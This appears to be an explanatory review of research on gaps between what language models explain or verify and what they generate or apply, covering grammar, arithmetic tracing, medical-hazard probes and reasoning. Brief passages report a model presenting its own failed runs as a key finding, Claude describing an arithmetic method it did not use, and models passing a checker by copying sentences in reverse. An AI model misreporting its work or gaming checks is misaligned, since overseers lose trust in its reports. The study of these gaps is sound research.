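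Commercial models show the first order on real facts. For scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12). In the other 27% of cases it accepts both or neither, which leaves the dispute unsettled. Asking the model about each proposed score is still much more useful than asking it for the score.

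The evidence that commercial models keep outdated answers is weaker. Davidson and colleagues used the weekly Billboard chart and found that models were less likely to reject a song in the wrong position if it had held that position a week earlier or later. This may be left over from an update, or it may be an ordinary mistake about dates.

### When to expect each order

Davidson and colleagues divide generation-verification gaps into three classes. All three describe models that verify better than they generate, so the results of West and colleagues fit none of them. The classes still help work out when models should verify better than they generate and when the reverse should be true.

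Factual gaps concern recall. Recognising a name is easier than remembering it, for people as well as models, because a weak memory of the fact may be enough to tell it from an alternative. The size of this advantage depends on the alternative, since rejecting "London" as the capital of France takes more knowledge than rejecting "Banana". A model should be better at verifying than recalling facts that are rare in its training data, and this difference should shrink for common facts. Facts that have been updated are an exception to this pattern.

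Computational gaps arise when checking a solution takes less work than finding one. A sudoku, for example, is quicker to check than to solve. Davidson and colleagues' claim that generating is provably harder for many problems is a little too strong for the classic cases, since whether P equals NP is still an open question. For many tasks, checking is also no easier than solving. Making sure that 93,810 × 24,592 has been multiplied correctly more or less requires multiplying again. GPT-4o's rhyme does involve a computational gap, because hearing that two words do not rhyme is easier than finding a word that rhymes and also makes sense.

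Aesthetic gaps concern quality that is hard to measure objectively. Readers can recognise great prose they could never write, and Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred the outputs of stronger models to their own. But aesthetic tasks are also where models seem most likely to produce good work that they cannot judge. A writer needs only one acceptable story and can choose the easiest, while a judge has to assess any story it is given. Language models are also trained first to produce plausible prose.

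Models should be better at judging answers than producing them when a task has few right answers and a quick way to check them. They may be better at producing answers when many are acceptable and the bad ones are hard to tell from the good. This is true of most of the tasks West and colleagues used, such as continuing a conversation or summarising an article.

### Stronger models as judges of hard answers

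Verification matters most when nobody knows the answer. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and wanted models to screen the proposed solutions. To test whether models could do this, they first used difficult exam questions with known answers from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

As models got stronger, their accuracy rose faster at judging answers than at giving them. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in this comparison, answered 20% of the questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy.

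The two figures, 45 points apart, are not comparable because nearly all the answers were wrong, so a judge could do well by rejecting everything. In a related test with 500 answers, the reported precision and recall imply that 65 answers, or 13%, were correct. Rejecting all 500 would have given an accuracy of 87%. The best system Nie and colleagues list, an elaborate combination of two models, reached 85.4%.

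Separating right answers from wrong ones gives a better picture. These figures follow from the results for a simple prompt that asked whether the answer was correct:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 11% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 13% | 55% |
| o3 | 78% | 55% | 67% |

A model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones would average 50%. Claude scored barely above that and approved almost everything, while o3 showed some ability. Its 67% average is about a third of the way from guessing to perfect, compared with 20% accuracy at answering, so o3 may still be better at verifying, but by much less than 45 points. Stronger models still show an improvement after this correction.

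Models that answered more questions correctly were not always better at judging answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, outscored o3 on the questions but was the weaker judge. Models also overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same company. Requiring answers to pass several rounds of checks unanimously removed most of this bias.

On the unsolved questions, 144 of the models' answers passed that procedure. Experts checked 91 of them and found ten to be correct. Many of the others cited references that did not exist. People had failed to answer these questions for at least two years, so ten correct answers is a respectable result for models from 2025. But the models did poorly as judges, approving about eight wrong answers for every correct one among those checked.

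### Preferring their own work

The same problem appears in more recent models on ordinary office tasks. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round in which Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment but set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

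In both cases, the model could do much of the work but did not identify what was wrong with the result. A second round in November tested this more directly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

That finding fits the claim that models can be better at generating work than at judging it. However, the models' work was worse than the human work, so this is not an example of a poor judge producing excellent work. The test was also selective, because the models could compare the human work with the weaker model work, and they chose the weaker.

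It is uncertain why models prefer their own answers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews several explanations. A model's own answers may sometimes be better, though the bias remains after researchers account for quality. Models may favour familiar text, and their own text is the most familiar. Or a model may write in a certain style and also rate that style highly, in which case it has no preference for its own text as such. The crowd workers employed by West and colleagues shared some of this taste, and often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones for being longer, more elegant and more informative.

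Pairs of equally good answers can isolate a model's bias towards its own answers, because quality can't explain a consistent preference between them. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Yang and colleagues that used such pairs with 20 models. More capable models were no less biased than others, and sometimes more. Nie and colleagues had found less bias in o3 than in o3-mini, but that comparison covers only two models from one company.

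The bias varies in strength. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories and found that they only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. If the preference is mainly for a style, it should be weak when all the candidates are model-written stories and strong when a model's chart or report is compared with one by a person who writes quite differently. Rewriting the human work in the model's style, without changing its content, would be a simple test of this.

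## Using rules the model cannot state

People can disagree about whether a model was wrong to rate its own chart above another. There is less room for disagreement about grammar, because researchers can use two sentences that differ by one word, only one of which is correct. They can also measure which sentence a model is more likely to write, without asking it any questions.

### Two ways to test the same sentences

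Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate both methods with "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. Both sentences begin with "Every child", so only the later words affect the comparison. With invented probabilities:

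| Sentence | Probability of "has" or "have" | Probability of "studied" next | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every child has studied | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Every child have studied | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |

This model is 50 times as likely to write the grammatical sentence as the ungrammatical one, so it counts as correct. The method works only for closely matched pairs, because length and rare words also make a sentence less probable.

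The second method is to number the sentences, ask the model which is better English, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the answers "1" and "2". To answer correctly, the model also has to follow the question and match each number to its sentence. It may favour whichever sentence comes first, so Hu and Levy showed each pair in both orders.

Choosing the grammatical sentence is a classification task, which is a form of application. Hu and Levy and the later grammar studies described here compare what a model tends to write with what it answers about the same sentences. None of them tested whether models could state the rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb, though many of the models probably could. Liu and colleagues tested explanation more directly by having models state a hidden rule.

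Hu and Levy tested six models, all now very old, from a Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters to versions of GPT-3.5. Measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave results as good as or better than asking them questions. The two methods agreed less as the questions became less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't show that the model lacks the rule.

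They compare this to the linguist's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows about the language, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. They suggest that a model's sentence probabilities reflect its competence and its answers reflect its performance. This fits models that do better when judged by probability, but it is harder to apply to models that do better when asked, since their performance would exceed their competence.

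### Do the answers come from the probabilities?

Some language models can use rules they cannot state. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when judged by the probabilities they assigned than when asked directly, while the reverse was true of larger models.

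Most models were accurate by both methods but made different mistakes with each. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. If each method were right on 90% of pairs, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that when one method is wrong, the other is also wrong only about a third of the time.

Song and colleagues tested whether a model uses its own probabilities to answer such questions, which they call introspection. If it does, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. In some comparisons, the similar model was the same model trained from a different random starting point.

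They found no such advantage. A model's answers tended to match the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. The result was the same when models chose the more likely next word, even in strings of random words, where the two measurements could not agree simply because both favored a correct answer.

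The result doesn't depend on the comparison between near-identical copies, which is weak by itself because an advantage would be hard to detect there. Models from other families also matched at least as well as their similarity predicted. It is still a null result, and Song and colleagues could not test most commercial models because their developers don't release the probabilities.

If the result holds more widely, a model answers questions about grammar from what it has learned about English, much as it would answer questions about another writer's sentences. That would explain how it can follow a rule in its own writing but misjudge a sentence that breaks the rule.

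### The inarticulate gap in 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison to 101 languages, with 121,305 sentence pairs that test whether verbs and participles agree with their subjects. They used six families of open models, including Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3 and 4, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 3.5. For models trained to act as assistants, they define the "inarticulate gap" as

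gap = accuracy by probability − accuracy by question

A positive gap is supposed to measure grammatical knowledge that the model has but cannot express when asked. In Gemma 3, the gap shrank with model size. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, it fell from 22.8 percentage points in the smallest model to 3.8 in the largest. In the 38 languages with the next most web text, it fell from 19.8 points to 4.4.

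Base models have a gap too, so the answer format probably accounts for part of the gap. The assistant version of a model tended to have a large gap in the same languages as its base model.

Separating the two accuracies shows where the gap comes from. These are averages over all 101 languages for the largest model tested in three of the families:

| Model | Version | By probability | By question | Gap |
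|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 80.9% | 54.5% | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Assistant | 79.2% | 57.3% | 21.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Base | 84.2% | 73.2% | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Assistant | 79.5% | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Base | 85.6% | 84.4% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Assistant | 76.1% | 82.3% | −6.2 |

Assistant training halved Gemma 3's gap, mainly because accuracy by probability fell by almost five points. Accuracy by question rose by less than one point. Gemma 4's gap became negative because both accuracies fell, and accuracy by probability fell much further.

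Chen and Jumelet interpret this fall as a loss of grammatical ability. In one English example, the base version of Gemma 4 preferred "The points system acts as a guide" and the assistant version preferred "act". It would be surprising if a model this capable had forgotten such a basic rule. The measurement may instead be poorly suited to assistants. Chen and Jumelet scored the assistant versions on bare sentences inside a chat format, where a sentence with no request or context is unusual. When they introduced each sentence with a short English phrase naming its language, Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 79.8%. This recovered some of the loss, but most of it remains unexplained.

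Llama had a large gap, but it got only 57% of the questions right, and guessing would get half, so in most languages it may have had trouble with the task of answering "1" or "2". If so, its gap is weak evidence about whether it could express what it knows in some other way. Chen and Jumelet also turned off chain of thought in the models that have it, so their results concern immediate answers.

### Adding 36 and 59

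Probabilities show what a model tends to write, but researchers have to examine its computation to learn how it produces that text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers without writing out any steps.

The schoolbook method for 36 + 59 starts with the ones column. 6 + 9 is 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. In the tens column, 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, so the answer is 95.

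Claude did two things in parallel. One part of the network estimated the sum at about 92. Another part determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5, much as people remember that 6 + 9 = 15. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

This works because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so a rough sum that is off by less than five still gives the right answer. Wrong answers might not show which method a model used, either. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, but so does combining a rough sum of 84 with the correct last digit.

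When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is a correct way to add, but it is not how the model had reached its answer. Its explanation resembles those of the shoppers who gave reasons for choosing a pair of stockings but denied that the pair's position had mattered.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own internal method of calculating. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that training data contain many examples of people describing their own thoughts, so a model can learn to produce such descriptions whether or not they are true of it.

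The experiment shows that Claude did not report the method it used, but it does not show that Claude could not state it. People who ask "How did you get that?" often want a method they can check, and the schoolbook method is a helpful reply. Claude might also be able to describe the estimate-and-last-digit method if someone asked for a mental shortcut.

The evidence for the method is fairly good because the researchers also changed the computation. They found that the same "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" component was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal in an academic citation. When they replaced it with the component for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But Anthropic says that its tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation and that some of what they show may be an artefact. The result also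 concerns sums done without written steps, and a model that writes out each column may really use the carrying it describes.

### Hazards that a probe can find

A model can also contain information that its answer leaves out. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* describes internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that can become active without Claude writing that word.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a large gap of this kind in medicine. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 descriptions of patients or messages from them and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous. The model flagged 65 of these, or 45.1%.

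Basu and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They trained the probes on the physicians' labels for some of the cases and tested them on the rest. The best probe separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. They subtracted 45.1% from this and described the result as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

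The two figures are on different scales. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazardous case a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 50%. The 45.1% is sensitivity, the share of hazardous cases caught, and false alarms do not affect it. A model that called every case hazardous would have a sensitivity of 100% and an AUROC of 50%.

Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly (96%). The model classified 281 correctly (70%), catching 65 hazards and passing 216 benign cases. The gap in accuracy is 26 points, about half the published figure.

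Some of the remainder comes from how the researchers scored the answers. A program searched them for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", even though the prompt said that a care coordinator was asking. When the program used a better list of phrases, the model's score rose to 105 hazards caught, or 72.9%, which means that just over half of its apparent misses had been scoring errors.

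### What the probe may have learned

Even a fair comparison would not show that the model knew about the hazards it missed. A statistician might predict from a doctor's notes which patients had an illness the doctor overlooked. The notes would contain the relevant information, but the doctor may not have recognised what it meant. The probe had a similar advantage, because it learned from the physicians' labels which patterns went with hazards.

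The probe could also have separated hazardous from benign cases partly by their source. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages. A classifier with no medical knowledge that labelled every physician-written case hazardous and every real message benign would be right on 320 of the 400 cases, or 80%. That is ten points higher than the accuracy of the model's answers as originally scored.

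A classifier that used only the source of each message would have an AUROC of only about 83%, so the source cannot fully explain the probe's success. But the probe already reached 96% at the first layer that Basu and colleagues measured, before the model had done most of its processing. Much of the information it used may therefore have come from the words in the messages, such as the names of drugs or symptoms. Training the same kind of classifier on simple word counts would test this. If it did nearly as well, the probe's success would mostly reflect the wording of the messages rather than the model's processing.

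To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes, as Anthropic did with the last digit. In a similar test, Basu and colleagues identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards and set the 20 most strongly associated to the levels typical of hazards the model had caught. This did not change which hazards the model caught.

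This might mean that the model does not use those features, but the intervention may have been ineffective. Changing random features had no effect either, and Basu and colleagues suspect that later layers compensated for the change. Another intervention pushed the model's internal state towards its average for the hazards it had caught. This corrected 19 of the 79 original misses but made the model miss four of the 65 hazards it had caught before. That is better evidence that something in the internal state affects the answers. However, Basu and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the intervention caused in benign cases, so the model may just have become more inclined to recommend a doctor.

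## Whether newer and reasoning-trained models show smaller gaps

GPT-4o, which wrote a line that did not rhyme and then recognised the mistake, was released in 2024, and current models can do much harder tasks. The gap between what they can explain and what they can apply is not necessarily smaller, though, because models can also get better at explaining. Suppose an older model explains 60 of 100 concepts correctly and can apply 50 of those, while a newer one explains 95 and can apply 75 of those. The newer model is better at both, but it fails to apply 21% of the concepts it explains, compared with 17% for the older one.

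### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should give the models they compare the same questions, and score explanation and application on the same concepts. A higher application score alone could mean that the gap is smaller or only that the model is better overall.

Researchers also need to know whether each model could write out its reasoning before answering, and how long its output could be, because a model that reaches the length limit halfway through a correct argument gets the same score as one that cannot solve the problem.

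Finally, the newer model must not have been trained on the questions. Mancoridis and colleagues published theirs in 2025, so a 2026 model that did well on them might have had the answers in its training data. New questions of the same kind would avoid this, but someone would have to check that they were equally hard.

### Reasoning models in the potemkin study

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a good pair to compare because the company trained both from the same base model and then gave R1 much more reinforcement learning on reasoning. GPT-4o and o3-mini are less closely matched, and o3-mini took only the two tests in which models judge their own output. Mancoridis and colleagues report the rates below, where lower is better, with standard errors in brackets.

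| Measure | Models | Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | V3, R1 | 0.57 (0.05) | 0.47 (0.05) | 1.4 |
| Generating | V3, R1 | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.39 (0.09) | 0.1 |
| Editing | V3, R1 | 0.36 (0.05) | 0.52 (0.05) | 2.3 |
| Incoherence | V3, R1 | 0.13 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.02) | 2.5 |
| Incoherence | GPT-4o, o3-mini | 0.64 (0.05) | 0.03 (0.01) | 12 |
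| Marking own answers | V3, R1 | 0.38 (0.02) | 0.50 (0.02) | 4.2 |
| Marking own answers | GPT-4o, o3-mini | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.66 (0.04) | 2.8 |

The standard error of a difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For classifying, this is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07, so R1's lead of 0.10 could easily be noise. The two models were equally good at generating. R1 was worse at editing by 2.3 standard errors, which is more than noise would usually produce, but one difference of that size among seven comparisons is not very surprising.

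These calculations are approximate. V3 and R1 answered the same questions, so counting the questions that only one of them got right would give a more precise comparison. But errors may cluster by concept, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

The fall in incoherence from GPT-4o to o3-mini is far too large to be noise, but it reflects GPT-4o's unusually high score as much as the effect of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.3, which were not reasoning models either, scored only 0.09 and 0.19. The smaller fall from V3 to R1 probably better reflects the effect of reasoning training.

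Both reasoning models did worse at marking their own answers, and the difference between V3 and R1 is clear. However, a more capable model might do worse because it writes itself harder questions and subtler wrong answers. Having every model mark the same set of answers would settle this.

### Counting letters with reasoning on and off

A cleaner way to study reasoning is to switch it on and off in the same model. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, using letter counting as a preliminary check for a study of shopping agents. They asked six models five questions, such as how many times "w" appears in the invented word "waspbewwy". Each model answered each question 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with it set to high.

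With reasoning, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%. On "waspbewwy", GPT-5.4 went from 0 correct answers in 100 to 100 in 100. These repetitions show that its mistake on this word was very stable, but not that it would fail on 100 different words. Without reasoning, it still got "raspberry" right 95 times.

Halimeh and colleagues also checked how often the models spelled the word out in their visible answers when reasoning was off:

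| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning high | Spelled the word out, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two Claude models counted letters perfectly with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning off removed their hidden chain of thought, but they mostly wrote the steps in the answer instead, so the result doesn't show that they could count letters without working through them. With reasoning off, the OpenAI models usually gave a short answer with no steps. GPT-5.4-mini accounts for more than half of the total improvement from turning reasoning on.

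All six models could probably explain how to count letters, though nobody asked them to. If so, GPT-5.4 had a gap on "waspbewwy" that disappeared when it wrote out the steps, but its ability to count without writing them out may not have changed.

### Better execution or more written steps

A newer model might do better than an older one because it can work out more before it writes anything, or because it writes more. Instructing both to give only an answer does not separate these possibilities, because models often write more than the answer anyway.

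Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared such requests with a stricter method they call a forced answer. They wrote the opening of the final answer into the model's reply and stopped the model at most 16 tokens later, which left almost no room for reasoning.

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max attempted 398 competition mathematics problems with its reasoning mode off. When asked for only the final answer, it wrote more than 16 tokens 79% of the time. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over the requested answers, but by 16.0 points over forced ones. A researcher who assumed the model had followed the request for only an answer would have concluded that it hardly needed written steps.

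Ariel and colleagues also saw the effect when they tested 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters on the same problems. The models' long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to those questions and 46.9% for answers with a full chain of thought. Even when the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", about a third of the answers were long.

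Forced answers can also show how much of a stronger model's advantage depends on writing out its reasoning. On the competition problems, a model that was 10 points more accurate than another on forced answers tended to gain about 11 points more from a chain of thought. Its total lead would then be about 21 points, roughly half from better immediate answers and half from better use of written steps. This pattern holds across models of different sizes and families, so it may not hold between one generation and the next.

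Starting a model's reply for it can also confuse the model, so a forced answer may understate what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The alternative is to switch reasoning off, but according to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests that do this.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Reasoning helps less consistently with theory of mind. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones on three sets of questions. The hardest set, HiToM, includes questions with up to four levels of nested belief, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks an object is.

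| Question set | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 69.4% | 54.9% | 60.7% | 74.7% |
| ToMATO | 78.2% | 74.9% | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| ToMBench | 76.3% | 80.1% | 79.7% | 81.8% |

R1 did much worse than V3 on HiToM, and raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest cut its accuracy from 83.8% to 69.3%. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on complex social questions, where a model may abandon a correct initial answer as it reasons further.

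A simpler explanation may be that the output limit cut off many of R1's wrong answers on HiToM before R1 reached a conclusion. The researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and R1's wrong answers form a large peak at that length.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B scored 48.1% on HiToM, but 70.6% when the researchers stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. The ordinary version scored 55.8%, so some reasoning helped as long as the model had room to finish. Repeating the test with a limit of 20,000 tokens would show whether longer thinking itself lowers scores. Cut-off answers are a less obvious explanation for the ToMATO results, where V3 still beat R1 although long wrong answers were less common.

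*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) offers contrary evidence. In its tests, reasoning models did significantly better than most ordinary models on most question sets, although GPT-4o sometimes matched them. Their lead was largest on FANToM, which gives credit only when a model answers every question of a given type correctly. This suggests that reasoning made the models more consistent, which matters here because an inconsistent model can explain a concept correctly and then misapply it.

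Written reasoning can also worsen performance outside social questions. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) reports that 82 of 95 models did worse on a set of 87 clinical tasks when prompted for a chain of thought. That result comes from prompting many kinds of model, so it doesn't measure the effect of training a model to reason.

### Following many rules at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gives some evidence about successive versions of the same models. Vasileva gave 15 models writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints, such as using exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. Programs checked every constraint, and a response succeeded only if it met all of them.

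| Model | Responses meeting every constraint | Number of constraints at which success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 23.2% | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.3% | 2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 31.6% | 3 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 49.6% | 6 |

The newer models in each family did much better, but better rule-following may not explain all of the improvement. Refusals made up about half of the failures on possible tasks for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, but only 17% for GPT-5.5. Output limits also affected the rankings, with Claude 4.7 Opus placing tenth at a limit of 4,096 tokens and second at 16,384. Prompting models to plan first made no consistent difference, and Vasileva did not compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

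When a model fails to follow all the rules on a long list, that is weak evidence that it misunderstands any of them, because a small chance of error on each rule can add up to a large chance of breaking at least one. The same is true of the steps in a long procedure.

Success can also be misleading. One constraint required sentence lengths, counted in words, to read the same forwards and backwards. Models met it 42% of the time when it was the only constraint and 14% of the time overall. In about a fifth of the successes, the model had copied earlier sentences in reverse order, which guarantees matching lengths. Llama 3.1 405B did this in 83% of its successes and the Claude models in at most 8%. Copying passes the program's check and arguably shows a good grasp of the rule, but the result isn't the kind of essay anyone wanted.

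### A define-then-use test on 2026 models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 32-concept potemkin benchmark on 2026 models. The closest substitute is the test in *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which is based on that benchmark and uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

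Newer models are much better at such puzzles. On a related set, *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) reports 10.5% accuracy for Qwen3-32B and 63.5% for the newer and slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B. But newer models still apply rules inconsistently. Given ten grids for each rule, Qwen3.5-27B got at least one right for 93% of the rules and all ten right for only 23%.

Beger and colleagues also tested explanation, by asking models to write a program that carries out the rule. This is a strict kind of explanation because researchers can run it. In separate conversations, the models had to judge whether pairs of grids followed the rule, generate a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work out a possible first grid from the second. The five models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5.

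The main test used 400 public puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 had reportedly trained on them, and the other models probably had too, so the researchers also made 50 new puzzles. At least one colleague had solved each new puzzle. The share of programs that passed was 57% to 79% on the public puzzles and 6% to 25% on the new ones. The new puzzles are probably harder, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop.

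When a model's program was correct but its answer on another task was wrong, the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. Beger and colleagues take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly stated. But a fully correct program can never agree with a wrong answer, so low agreement is almost guaranteed. It is more informative to ask how often models gave a wrong answer at all after writing a correct program. Their counts, added up over the five models, give these rates:

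| Task | Wrong, public puzzles | Wrong, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 7% | 19% |
| Generating | 16% | 40% |
| Working backwards | 10% | 30% |

The 2025 models misclassified about 27% of examples and failed 40% of generation tasks on concepts they had defined correctly. The new figures look better for classifying and no better for generating on unseen puzzles, but they can't show whether the gap has shrunk because the items are completely different.

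The rates for the new puzzles also overstate the gap. This analysis counted a program as correct if it worked on the puzzle's own examples, but only 67 of the 128 programs that did so for the new puzzles also passed a fuller test on freshly generated grids. Some models had therefore stated a slightly wrong rule and then applied it faithfully. Counting only wrong answers that contradict the model's own program lowers the rates for the new puzzles to 17% for classifying, 29% for generating and 23% for working backwards, which are still substantial gaps for models from 2026.

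The researchers also ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles without thinking. The share of its programs that passed fell from 66.8% to 48.0%, and its scores on the other four tasks fell by 9.5 to 22.7 points, so thinking improved both explanation and application. Thinking also seems to have narrowed the gap between them. Among the puzzles where its program passed, Claude passed all four other tasks on 56% with thinking (37.6 ÷ 66.8) and 45% without it (21.8 ÷ 48.0).

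That difference is probably larger than noise, and it comes from one model on one set of puzzles with both abilities scored. However, Claude had trained on those puzzles, so some of what looks like applying a rule may have been memory. The same comparison on the new puzzles would avoid this but need many more of them, because even with thinking, Claude's programs passed on only about 12 of the 50 in each run.

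## Prompts and training that make models use their own explanations

Beger and colleagues tested whether models could apply rules the models had written as programs. Each task came in a separate conversation, so a model judging a new pair of grids couldn't see its own program. An obvious remedy is to put the explanation in the context, where it can influence what the model writes next. Developers can also include the explanation in training, so that the model recalls it or acts on it without a reminder.

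### One rhyme judged three ways

A slant rhyme is a pair of words whose endings sound similar but not identical. Usually they share a final consonant after different vowels, as "worm" and "swarm" do. Suppose someone asks a model whether "cough" and "bough" (which rhymes with "cow") are a slant rhyme.

**Directly.** The model might say yes because both words end in the same four letters.

The model first writes its own definition, which is that slant rhymes have similar but not identical ending sounds. The definition directs it to sound rather than spelling, but "similar" is vague enough that the model could still answer yes.

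**After a checklist.** The model turns the definition into points and fills them in before it answers:

| Check | cough | bough | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel sound | as in "off" | as in "cow" | Different |
| Final consonant sound | f | none | Different |

The endings have no sound in common, so the answer is no. A current model might get this pair right immediately, but the checklist makes it write down the pronunciations before answering. Wang, Bansal and colleagues improved models' classification of fallacies with yes-or-no questions that worked in much the same way.

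A checklist helps only if the explanation behind it is correct. A model that followed a rule to compare final letters instead of final sounds would find "gh" in both words and wrongly conclude that they are a slant rhyme. When Liu and colleagues tested models on hidden rules, the models labelled examples more accurately than their own stated rules did, so following the stated rules would have lowered their accuracy. Checklists are more promising for familiar concepts, which models nearly always define correctly.

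### Writing down steps, facts or principles first

Chain-of-thought prompting became popular in 2022, when it made large models much better at school arithmetic problems. Reasoning models now write out their steps by default, so prompting them to do so matters less.

Two related methods specify what the model should write before it answers. In recall-first prompting, it lists relevant facts, such as how "bough" is pronounced. In step-back prompting, it states the general principle behind the question and then uses it to solve the problem. For the question about the truck and the car, it would first state the law that governs the forces in a collision. Step-back prompting should help most with questions like this one, which don't name the concept they depend on.

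Stating the principle does little if the model then fails to apply it. In the study by Yan and colleagues, models did not get noticeably better at addition when they explained their approach first. Committing to principles first also did not help GPT-5-mini in Singh's study.

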